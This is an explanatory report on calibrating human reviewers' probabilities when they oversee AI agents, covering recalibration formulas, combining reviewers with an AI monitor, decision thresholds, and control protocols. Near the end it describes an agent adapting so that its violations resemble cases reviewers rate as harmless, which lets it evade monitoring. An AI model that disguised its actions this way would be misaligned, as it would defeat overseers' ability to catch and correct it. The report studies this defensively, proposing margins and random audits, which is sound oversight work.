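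The rules on blame therefore matter more than the bonus. A reviewer who read the available evidence, recorded a reason and wrote 1% should not be punished if the case turns out to be a violation, since one in 100 such cases should be. Takáts proposes similar protection, a "safe harbor", for banks that report well. If the organization investigates only cases above 5%, whoever chose that limit should answer for leaving a 3% case alone.

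An organization also needs to discourage exaggeration. Takáts suggests charging banks a fee for each report. An organization could instead check each reviewer's average probability against the base rate, as described earlier, and require anyone whose average is far too high to explain it or retrain. The protection should not extend to a reviewer who never opened the transcript, because otherwise the safest way to do the job would be to write 0.1% on everything without reading it.

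## Correcting and combining reviewers' probabilities by formula

An organization can also correct its reviewers' probabilities afterwards instead of training them. If only 4% of the cases a reviewer rates at 10% turn out to be violations, software can replace each 10% with 4%. Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, present this as the alternative to training, which they consider difficult and often impractical. The reviewer doesn't have to learn anything, because whoever uses the reviewer's report applies the formula.

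### A correction with two parameters

The usual formula works on log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 10% has −2.2 and 90% has 2.2.

Corrected log-odds = a + b × stated log-odds

The parameter a moves every report in the same direction. If a is −1, the odds of each case fall to 37% of the odds the reviewer stated. The parameter b moves reports away from 50% if it is above 1 and toward 50% if it is below 1.

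| Stated probability | a = −1, b = 1 | a = 0, b = 1.5 | a = 0, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 4% | 4% | 25% |
| 50% | 27% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 77% | 96% | 75% |

The base-rate correction described earlier is a special case in which b is 1 and a follows from the two base rates. In the general case, an analyst estimates both a and b from the reviewer's record, choosing the values that give the corrected probabilities the best log score on cases with known answers. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) points out that the method works the same way for people and machines.

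Isotonic regression is more flexible. It assumes only that risk never falls as the stated probability rises. Suppose a reviewer gave 50 cases a probability of 20% and another 50 a probability of 30%, and that two cases in the first group and one in the second were violations. The procedure merges the groups and gives all 100 cases 3%. It continues merging until the observed share of violations never falls as the stated probability rises.

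This flexibility helps when a reviewer's errors have an unusual shape, such as accurate low probabilities and inflated high ones. The two-parameter formula can leave such a reviewer miscalibrated even with unlimited data, as *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) shows. But isotonic regression needs more cases. *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) compared the two methods on the output of machine learning models. The two-parameter method did better with fewer than about 200 to 1,000 cases, and isotonic regression did as well or better above that. At least 3% of the cases in their data were positive, whereas if one case in 1,000 is a violation, 1,000 ordinary cases contain only one on average.

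With few cases, isotonic regression can also produce false certainty, like the 100% based on only two of the practice cases described earlier. *Beyond ECE* (Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja, 2026) found that isotonic regression left risky overconfidence on 11 of 15 data sets, compared with three for the two-parameter method. The two-parameter method is therefore the better starting point for reviewers. However, *Probability calibration*, in the documentation for the widely used software library scikit-learn, warns that this method can also have problems when one outcome is much rarer than the other.

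### Results with human forecasters

Much of the evidence comes from the forecasting tournaments that also tested training. In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) averaged people's forecasts on about 80 yes-or-no questions and corrected the averages using only b. For people who rated themselves as more expert, the best b was 2.4, and the Brier score improved from 0.187 to 0.148. For the others, the best b was 3.1, and the score improved from 0.196 to 0.139. These gains of 21% and 29% are somewhat inflated, because the researchers fitted b to the same questions.

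Turner and colleagues, whose work Han and Budescu summarize, ran a stricter test with 1,401 other volunteers. The researchers estimated a and b on nine-tenths of 176 questions, tested them on the remaining tenth, and repeated this with a different tenth each time until they had covered every question. The best simple method corrected each person's forecast and then averaged the log-odds. Its Brier score was 27% better than a plain average's, and it did better on 86% of the questions.

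The fitted values were about −0.7 for a and 1.16 for b, which turn 10% into 4% and 50% into 33%. The volunteers had overstated the chance that something would happen, and on most questions nothing happened. Reviewers of AI agents also judge mostly uneventful cases, so they might need a similar correction. Fitting separate parameters for each volunteer improved the average score only slightly and gave worse results than shared parameters on 74% of the questions. An organization could begin with one formula for the whole team, which would let it pool the few violations its reviewers have seen.

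Han and Budescu tested corrections on individual economists whom the European Central Bank surveys every quarter. Applying a value of b estimated from the previous year's forecasts improved 79% of forecasts for the current year and cut the average Brier score by about a third. For forecasts further ahead, the same approach worsened the average score in eight of nine comparisons. One likely reason is that the results of long-range forecasts arrive years later, when the economy and the panel of forecasters have both changed.

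### Where a correction fails

Reviewers of AI agents may have the same problem as the long-range forecasters, since some violations are discovered only months later. By then the company may have switched to a new agent, changed its monitor or trained the reviewer. A formula fitted to the reviewer's old habits can then make the probabilities less accurate. Suppose it turns 10% into 4%, as in the volunteers' case, and the reviewer then learns from feedback to say 4%. The formula will turn that correct answer into about 1%. An organization that trains its reviewers needs to re-estimate the parameters afterwards.

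Each new estimate requires many violations, and innocent cases can't make up for a shortage of them. If investigators confirm violations in 15 of a reviewer's cases in a year, the corrected odds could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.7, even if b were known exactly. Planted cases can supply more violations, provided the analyst adjusts for their share of the queue.

Such formulas don't improve discrimination, because they don't reorder the cases. The people who judged transcripts in the sabotage study did little better than chance, so a good formula would move nearly all their answers close to the base rate. The resulting probabilities would be better calibrated but not much more useful.

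Reviewers who know about the formula may also exaggerate their reports to offset it. A reviewer who thinks the probability is 10% and expects the software to record 4% can say 20%, which the volunteers' formula turns into 9%. The next estimate of the parameters will include these inflated reports, and the formula will then lower them further. An organization can reduce this temptation by scoring reviewers on the numbers they state rather than the corrected ones.

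### Two reviewers who each say 10%

A second reviewer can add information that no correction of the first reviewer's numbers could supply. Suppose one case in 100 is a violation, and two calibrated reviewers each give a case a 10% probability of being one. The base-rate odds are 1/99 and each reviewer's odds are 1/9, so each has found evidence 11 times as likely in a violation as in an innocent case.

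One reviewer may have noticed a refused database request, and the other a misleading line in the agent's summary. If these clues are independent, meaning that neither makes the other more or less likely once it is settled whether the case is a violation, their strengths multiply:

Combined odds = 1/99 × 11 × 11 = 121/99, or a probability of 55%

If both reviewers noticed only the same refused request, it counts once:

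Combined odds = 1/99 × 11 = 1/9, or a probability of 10%

Most pairs of reviewers will share some but not all of their evidence. Suppose both saw a clue with a strength of 5.5, and each also saw a different clue with a strength of 2. Each reviewer still has evidence with a strength of 11, but together they have 5.5 × 2 × 2, or 22, which gives a combined probability of 18%. Treating overlapping evidence as independent exaggerates the answer. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* illustrates this error with medical tests that tend to give false positives for the same patients.

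A plain average gives 10% in all three situations. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, argue that averaging can be a fair compromise between opinions but can't be justified as a way to use everyone's evidence. Multiplication suits people with private information. Dietrich explains in separate work that it also requires the base rate, because current opinions alone don't show how far people have moved from it. If the base rate were 10%, two reports of 10% would suggest that neither reviewer had found anything unusual, and the combined figure would stay at 10%.

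This is why an organization can't just copy the correction that worked for Baron and colleagues. They moved averages away from 50%, partly because each forecaster had held back, knowing that others had different information. With b at 2, that correction would turn an average of 10% into 1.2%, even though both reviewers gave a probability ten times the base rate of 1%. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (2016) describes the aim more precisely as moving the average away from the prior probability, which here is the base rate. Setting a to 4.6 and b to 2 does that, and gives the same 55% as the multiplication.

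Flags leave out the probabilities used in this calculation. If both reviewers flag only cases above 20%, each will pass this one, and the organization will have two apparent votes for innocence on a case that is more likely than not a violation. Two flags are also hard to combine, because each could stand for 21% or 95%. An analyst who knows the reviewers' hit rates and false alarm rates can calculate what a flag means on average, but not in a particular case. The main reason each reviewer gives for an estimate also helps show whether they relied on the same clue.

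### Adding the monitor's score

The AI monitor can count as another reviewer. An analyst first converts its score into a probability, using either of the two methods above, and then estimates how much weight each report deserves:

Combined log-odds = a + b₁ × reviewer's log-odds + b₂ × monitor's log-odds

If both reports are calibrated and rest on independent evidence, b₁ and b₂ are both 1, and a is the negative of the base-rate log-odds. If both always rest on the same evidence, b₁ and b₂ add up to 1 and a is zero. Past cases with known answers show where a particular reviewer and monitor fall between these extremes. The reviewer's weight could be small, since Anthropic's testers stopped only six dangerous commands that the monitor had allowed.

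A common mistake would be to count the monitor's flag twice. In the earlier example, 0.1% of all cases were violations, but 1.8% of flagged cases were. A reviewer who knows that the monitor flagged a case should start from 1.8%, so the reviewer's probability already accounts for the flag. Suppose the reviewer and the monitor then both arrive at 10%, and their evidence apart from the flag is independent. Multiplying from the 1.8% base rate gives about 41%. Multiplying from the 0.1% base rate counts the flag twice and gives 92%.

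Showing the reviewer the monitor's score causes the same problem and makes it harder to correct. In the earlier case, the base rate is 1%, and the reviewer's own evidence and the monitor's each support 10%. A reviewer who sees the score and combines the two perfectly will report 55%. If the software then counts the monitor's 10% again, it will arrive at 93%. Real reviewers will give the score some unknown weight, so the analyst can't subtract it afterwards.

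### How advice changes the threshold

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) shows that advice can change people's judgments without changing their overall accuracy. In the experiment, 290 people decided whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme, with feedback in ten practice rounds and none in ten test rounds. The AI advice was right 70% of the time. One group received no advice. Three groups received a recommendation, the first on its own, the second with an explanation, and the third with tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation.

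People without advice were reluctant to report a theme, and a recommendation made them less reluctant. It lowered their response bias, c, by 0.19 on its own, by 0.21 with tools for exploring the evidence and by 0.34 with an explanation. The group that explored evidence without a recommendation did not differ significantly from the group without help. Neither sensitivity nor the Brier score differed significantly between the groups, so an organization that tracked only those measures would have missed the change.

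The largest of these shifts would matter in AI review. If c dropped by 0.34, the earlier reviewer with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate would catch 95% of violations but also flag nearly 10% of innocent cases. Among 10,000 cases with ten violations, the reviewer would raise about 460 more false alarms and catch, on average, half a violation more.

Benk and Miller tested members of the public on word puzzles, so the size of the shift may not carry over to professional reviewers. People who knew more about the task were more sensitive but no less affected by the advice, so expertise may not protect against it. The direction of the shift could also differ, because a monitor that calls nearly every case harmless might make reviewers more reluctant to flag. In the blood cell experiment described earlier, cautious AI probabilities made people more cautious too.

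If the monitor's advice shifted every report by the same amount, changing a would correct the shift. But Benk and Miller found that people who received a recommendation, with or without an explanation, lowered their thresholds further between practice and test, so a correction estimated in the first week might be wrong by the second.

It is safer for the reviewer to record one probability before seeing the monitor's score and explanation, and another afterward. The software combines the first probability with the score. The second is useful when the monitor points to something the reviewer overlooked. An analyst can compare both probabilities with the outcomes of past cases to find out whether reviewers improve their estimates after seeing the score or merely move toward it.

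## What probabilities add to decisions about AI actions

When a reviewer gives an action a 2% chance of being a violation, whether to stop it still depends on the disruption that stopping it would cause and the loss it would prevent.

### The threshold for stopping an action

Suppose stopping an action costs C, in delay and in somebody's time, whether or not the action turns out to be innocent. If the action is a violation, stopping it prevents a loss of L. With p for the probability of a violation, the expected costs are:

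Cost of stopping = C
Expected cost of allowing = p × L

Stopping has the lower expected loss when p × L exceeds C, so the decision threshold for p is C/L. The table shows this calculation for two actions by an AI agent.

| | Irreversible payment | Reversible edit |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of stopping (C) | 1 | 1 |
| Loss prevented (L) | 500 | 5 |
| Decision threshold (C/L) | 0.2% | 20% |
| Reviewer's suspicion probability | 2% | 10% |
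| Expected cost of allowing | 10 | 0.5 |
| Cheaper choice | Stop | Allow |

A reviewer who flags everything above 5% passes the payment and stops the edit, and both decisions are wrong. An organization could teach reviewers a separate flagging threshold for each type of action, but it would have to retrain them whenever C or L changed. A probability stays usable after such a change.

Banks face the same choice with card payments. In *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud*, Höppner, Baesens and colleagues (2020) derive a threshold for each transaction by dividing the cost of contacting the card holder by the amount at stake. If a €1,000 payment has a 10% chance of being fraudulent, allowing it costs €100 on average. If an investigation costs €10, the bank should block the payment, even though it is probably legitimate.

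If stopping an action does harm only when the action was innocent, the threshold becomes C/(C + L). *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives a medical example in which missing a cancer is four times as harmful as an unnecessary procedure, so the patient should have the procedure when the risk of cancer exceeds 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. The new formula barely changes the threshold for the payment in the table, but it lowers the threshold for the edit from 20% to 17%.

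L includes only the loss that stopping the action would prevent. If the company could recover half of a bad payment afterwards, L would be 250 and the threshold 0.4%. Reviewers don't need to know any of this if they report likelihood and harm separately, as on the form described earlier.

### When a ranking is enough

Calibration adds nothing when one reviewer rates 500 similar edits and the organization can investigate exactly 20 of them. The organization only needs to know which edits rank highest, as with ranked alerts in a security operations center.

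Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, likewise show that when scores are used to predict which of a language model's answers are wrong and the review budget is fixed, changing the scores without changing their order does not change which answers get reviewed. AUROC can be a poor guide to how well scores rank answers for a fixed budget, because it reflects the share of errors caught at every possible budget. In one test, AUROC did not establish a difference between two scores, yet one of them caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors when reviewers could check only 5% of answers. An organization that can run 20 investigations should therefore compare reviewers by how many violations they place in their top 20.

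A good ranking doesn't show that the top-ranked case is a real problem. *Look Here, Then Decide* (2026) describes a system that searches software for security flaws and uses its scores only to decide which suspected flaws to examine first. The system then confirms each one by analyzing the surrounding code and reproducing the fault.

Few organizations have a fixed capacity. *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023) considers a hospital with only three free intensive care beds, which limits how much good a risk model can do. If the hospital can convert surgical beds for patients at very high risk, it recovers some of the lost benefit, but each false alarm costs more. A review team that can call in extra investigators is in a similar position. If an extra investigation costs 10 and would prevent a loss of 100 when there is a real problem, it is worth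 opening only if the probability of a real problem exceeds 10%. A ranking of cases can't show whether it does.

### When calibration changes the decision

Calibration also matters when the stakes differ. Suppose an investigator has time for one more case and must choose between a payment rated at 2% and an edit rated at 60%. With the losses in the table, the expected loss is 10 for the payment and 3 for the edit, so the payment should come first. If the reviewer had understated the payment's probability as 0.5%, the two cases would still be ranked in the same order by probability, but the payment's expected loss would appear to be 2.5, and the investigator would open the edit instead.

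Some evidence from fraud detection suggests that this matters in practice. In *Improving Credit Card Fraud Detection with Calibrated Probabilities*, Correa Bahnsen, Stojanovic and colleagues (2014) tested decisions based on expected cost, using data from a large European card processor. Calibrating the probabilities first reduced the losses from fraud. Models trained on the full data also did significantly better than models trained on a set with most of the legitimate payments removed. This resembles the problem with practice sets that contain too many violations, although the evidence concerns software rather than human reviewers.

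Reviewers who share a queue also need a common scale. Suppose two reviewers each have five cases near the top of the queue. The first correctly gives each case a 10% probability of being a violation, while the second gives each 20% when the real probability is 4%. If there is time for only five investigations, all five go to the second reviewer's cases, and the organization can expect to find 0.2 violations instead of 0.5. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) discusses this problem for ratings in general. A common remedy is to discard the numbers and keep only each reviewer's ranking. That works tolerably if reviewers receive similar cases at random, since the organization can investigate the top few from each. But if one reviewer handles payments and another handles test environments, their top cases may have very different probabilities.

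A well-calibrated reviewer's probabilities can become inaccurate if someone filters the cases afterwards. Suppose a reviewer gives each of 1,000 cases a 5% chance of being a violation, and 50 of them are. If a colleague then forwards only the 200 that the AI monitor also marked as suspicious, and these include 40 of the violations, the real rate among the forwarded cases is 20%. *Lost in the Funnel* (2026) reports such a case in an online advertising system, where calibration got worse between the model's output and the final decision because of how the system selected candidates. An organization should check calibration on the cases that reach the decision-maker.

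### Choosing among several responses

An organization can do more than stop or allow an action. Gaube and colleagues, whose human oversight framework appeared earlier, list interventions from correcting a single output to halting a process or redesigning the system. Suppose a violation would cause a loss of 100 if nobody intervened, and the organization has four possible responses.

| Response | Cost of the response | Loss that remains if the action is a violation | Cheapest when the probability is |
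|---|---|---|---|
| Log the action | 0 | 100 | Below 2% |
| Ask the user to confirm | 1 | 50 | 2% to 10% |
| Pause the agent and investigate | 5 | 10 | 10% to 50% |
| Shut the agent down | 10 | 0 | Above 50% |

The expected loss from each response is the loss the response itself causes plus the probability times the remaining loss. At 10%, for example, the expected loss is 1 + 5 for asking and 5 + 1 for pausing, so the two are equally good. The best response is different for each of four cases rated at 1%, 5%, 30% and 80%, but a flag can divide them into only two groups.

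The best response also depends on how well each one works. The table assumes that asking the user prevents half of the loss. If users caught only 14% of violations, about the rate at which Anthropic's testers blocked dangerous commands, asking would never be the best response. The organization should then log cases with a probability of up to about 6% and pause the agent above that.

Some companies already use graded responses. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator agent asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. These levels depend mainly on the type of action, which is a rough guide to L. The calculation also needs a suspicion probability, because two emails from the same agent can carry very different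 risks.

### Estimating how many violations occurred

An organization can also add up probabilities to estimate the total number of violations. If a reviewer gives each of 2,000 edits a 0.5% chance of being a violation, the organization should expect about ten. If the cases are independent, the number will usually be between 4 and 17. If they all come from one version of an agent with a shared fault, it could be far higher or zero. A reviewer who could only flag or pass would probably have passed all 2,000, and the record would show no violations.

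The total expected loss across many cases can justify a decision that no single case would. With L at 5, each edit has an expected loss of 0.025, far below the cost of stopping it. The 2,000 edits have a total expected loss of 50, so a change to the agent's permissions that costs 30 and prevents these violations would be worthwhile. This use requires calibration throughout the low range, because a reviewer who wrote 2% instead of 0.5% on the same cases would predict 40 violations and an expected loss of 200.

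### Decision curves in medicine

Medical researchers have a method for testing whether probabilities improve decisions, called decision-curve analysis. It compares a risk model with two policies that need no model: treating everyone and treating no one. The comparison uses a measure called net benefit:

Net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t/(1 − t)) / n

Here t is the decision threshold and n is the number of patients. At a threshold of 20%, t/(1 − t) is one quarter, so four unnecessary treatments cancel out one useful one. A decision curve plots net benefit across the thresholds that patients or doctors might reasonably choose.

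The same comparison works for AI review. Suppose ten of 10,000 irreversible payments are violations, C is 1 and L is 500. The selective reviewer from the section on scoring gave a 30% probability of violation to twenty payments, six of which were violations, and 0.04% to the rest.

| Policy | Payments stopped | Violations allowed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 0 | 10 | 5,000 |
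| Stop everything | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Follow the selective reviewer | 20 | 4 | 2,020 |
| Follow the same reviewer, but with 0.4% in place of 0.04% | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |

The reviewer in the last row ranks the cases exactly as well as the reviewer in the row above, but gives every payment a probability above the 0.2% threshold. As a result, the organization pays twice what it would have paid with no reviewer.

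In *Calibration of risk prediction models*, Van Calster and Vickers studied such errors in simulations with 500,000 patients each. Miscalibration always reduced net benefit and sometimes made a model worse than treating everyone or no one. This happened when a model overstated risks at a threshold above the base rate, as in the last row, or understated them at a threshold below it. Miscalibration did less damage when discrimination was good or the threshold was close to the base rate.

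Models whose probabilities were too close to the base rate lost some benefit but were never worse than both simple policies. This is reassuring about cautious reviewers only if they shift their estimates toward the base rate. A quiz-based course might teach them to shift toward 50% instead.

Van Calster and Vickers also tested a model that predicted whether the lymph nodes remaining after treatment for testicular cancer contained only benign tissue. The model came from a Norwegian hospital where 52% of patients had only benign tissue. At an American center where the share was 27%, its predictions were too extreme. At some thresholds, using the model was worse than following one of the simple policies, but recalibrating it removed that harm.

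Even good probabilities may not change any decision. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Van Claster and colleagues, 2023) describes two models of prostate cancer risk for men with a suspicious blood test. Neither was better than giving all of these men a biopsy unless the threshold was above 30%, and few men would go without a biopsy at so high a risk. *External validation and logistic recalibration of POSSUM and P-POSSUM* reports that a recalibrated model of complications after liver surgery was no better, at any threshold from 5% to 50%, than treating every patient as high-risk. The published figures imply that about three-quarters of the patients had complications, so hardly anyone's risk fell below the threshold. AI review could have the opposite problem, where every risk is below the threshold. If an organization stops edits whose risk is above 20% and no edit's risk is above 10%, asking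 reviewers for precise probabilities won't affect which edits it stops.

Organizations can use a reviewer's probabilities without waiting for statistical proof. Vickers and colleagues argue that someone who has to decide now should choose the option with the highest expected benefit, even if its advantage isn't statistically significant. They give the example of a useful cancer model tested on 600 patients, which would have needed about 12,000 patients to reach significance at a threshold of 7.5%. An organization that has to decide on a pending payment can likewise act on its best estimate, and keep collecting cases with known answers to improve it.

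### Whether people use graded alarms well

A decision curve assumes that people act on the probability they receive. *Incremental Prognostic Value of Albumin-Anchored Inflammatory Ratios Beyond a SOFA-Based Model* points out that a decision curve can't show that a model would change what doctors do or improve patients' outcomes. Experiments on likelihood alarms come closer to testing whether people act on probabilities. These alarms have several levels, such as yellow for a possible fault and red for a probable one, while an ordinary alarm is either on or off.

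Sorkin and colleagues proposed likelihood alarms, which show how likely a problem is, in 1988. They found a benefit when people were busy, but tested only four participants. *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals* (Bustamante and Bliss, 2005) found that people with a likelihood alarm may respond to fewer signals but are more likely to respond to the true ones. The effect was clearest under a heavy workload.

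In a larger experiment, 60 people ran a simulated chemical plant. They ordered supplies while an alarm system checked a container of the finished product every eight seconds. Half had an ordinary alarm, and the others had a graded system that divided the same alerts into 52 warnings and 16 more reliable alarms. People with the ordinary alarm responded to about two-thirds of its alerts. Those with the graded system responded to 99% of the alarms and 31% of the warnings, made fewer wrong decisions and completed more orders.

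Other participants could open a picture of the container to check whether an alert was true, and they made equally few errors with either system. People with the ordinary alarm checked 92% of its alerts, while people with the graded system checked 92% of its warnings but only 37% of its alarms. The graded-system group again completed more orders. An investigator who receives a report about an AI agent can usually open the transcript, so graded reports may do more to save time than to prevent mistakes.

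The number of likelihood levels may matter too. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk found that participants made the fewest wrong decisions with four levels, more with three, and the most with an ordinary alarm.

Grading alerts doesn't always help. A later experiment with the same kind of chemical plant added an ordinary alarm with a stricter threshold, so that 69% of its alerts were real, up from 43% with the usual threshold. People with the strict alarm missed fewer faults than people with any other system, including one with four levels, because they responded to nearly every alert. Most people with four levels ignored the lowest warning, and about half treated the second-highest level like an alarm.

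The payment scheme explains much of the strict alarm's success. Participants lost the same amount for a missed fault as for an unnecessary repair, so they did best by responding whenever a fault was more likely than not. The strict alarm was set close to that point, so the extra levels couldn't lead to a better decision. In AI review, where the threshold may be 0.2% for one action and 20% for another, no single alarm setting would suit both. But the experiment is a good argument for software that converts a reviewer's probability into a recommended response, so that the recipient doesn't have to interpret the probability under pressure.

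Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, also found no benefit from a third level when student pilots watched for air traffic conflicts. That system's levels reflected the distance between aircraft, so it may not have been a true likelihood alarm. Graded alarms also had no advantage over ordinary ones in experiments where alerts took more effort to check. This result is more worrying for AI review, because reading a long transcript is much more work than looking at a picture of a container. Faults were also common in the chemical plant experiments, at about 30% of containers, and nobody had to distinguish a 0.1% chance from a 1% chance.

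### Rules for an AI system that may be untrustworthy

A control protocol is a set of rules for safely using an AI system that may be working against its operators. It could set C and L for each type of action, convert the monitor's score into a probability, and then allow the action, stop it or ask a reviewer.

Decision theory gives an upper limit on how much the reviewer's answer is worth. Without a reviewer, the organization chooses the option with the lower expected cost, which is C for stopping the action and p × L for allowing it. With a reviewer who is always right, it pays C only when the action is a violation, for an average cost of p × C. A review is therefore worth at most the difference, min(C, p × L) − p × C. The table gives this limit for the payment and the edit.

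| Monitor's probability | Payment (L = 500) | Edit (L = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.05 | 0.0004 |
| 0.2% | 1.00 | 0.008 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

A review is most valuable at the decision threshold, where the choice between stopping and allowing an action is closest. If each review costs 0.3, the protocol should consider sending a reviewer payments rated between 0.06% and 70%, but only edits rated between 7.5% and 70%. Outside those ranges, even a perfect reviewer wouldn't improve the decision enough to justify the cost. Real reviewers make mistakes, so the ranges should be narrower.

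### An AI system that adapts to its reviewers

The main objection to relying on calibration is that it describes past cases, and an AI system may change its behavior in response to review. Suppose a reviewer rated 9,000 cases at 0.1% and nine of them were violations, so the reviewer was perfectly calibrated on those cases. A new version of the agent then learns, by design or as a side effect of training on approved actions, to make its violations look like those cases. If 90 of the next 9,000 are violations, the real probability is 1%, but the reviewer still writes 0.1%. The organization allows payments it should stop, and nobody investigates them because the reviewer rated them so low.

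This objection is sound and applies equally to flags and to an AI monitor's scores. Gulati and Wunder exclude adversaries from their analysis for this reason, and say that users must revalidate a score whenever the model, data or use changes.

An organization can build a safety margin into the threshold. If it thinks a reviewer's probabilities could be up to ten times too low, it can divide the threshold by ten and stop edits above 2% instead of 20%. For irreversible payments, the threshold would fall from 0.2% to 0.02%. If one payment in 1,000 is a violation, the organization would stop nearly all payments. It would be simpler to require a second approval for every payment and not rely on the reviewer's probability.

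The organization can also check some cases at random, whatever their probability. An agent can't avoid these checks by making its actions look innocent, though it may still fool the checker. If experts check a random 2% of cases and recognize every violation they see, their chance of catching at least one violation is 18% if there are 10, 64% if there are 50 and 95% if there are 150. Random checks can therefore reveal repeated violations, but they are unlikely to catch a single disastrous action. To guard against one, the organization has to limit what the agent can do without approval.

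Recorded probabilities make the results of random checks easier to interpret. Among 3,000 cases rated at 0.1%, the organization should expect about three violations. If it finds 12, it has good reason to stop relying on the old record.

### What a person adds to an AI monitor

Once an AI monitor has scored a case, a reviewer's probability can improve the decision only if the reviewer has information that the monitor lacks. Only six dangerous commands were blocked by Anthropic's testers alone, which suggests that people who just reread the same transcript will rarely add much.

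Reviewers can often find out things that aren't in the transcript. Suppose the monitor gives a payment a 2% chance of being a violation, ten times the threshold. A reviewer who calls the finance department and learns that someone there ordered the payment may lower the probability to 0.01%, and the organization can release the payment. Or suppose the monitor gives an edit a 10% chance, and the reviewer knows that the agent's user had forbidden changes to that file. The probability might rise to 40%, and the organization should stop the edit. A rise to only 15% would have improved the estimate without changing the decision from what it was at 10%.

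An organization can test whether its reviewers are worth what they cost by taking cases with known answers and comparing the total losses from decisions based on the monitor alone with the losses when it combines the monitor's and reviewers' estimates. Even a reviewer who knows something the monitor doesn't can make decisions worse if the probability they report is far enough off. Van Calster and Vickers found a similar problem when they added a useful new measurement to a well-calibrated model. The larger model sometimes led to worse decisions than the original because its probabilities were miscalibrated.
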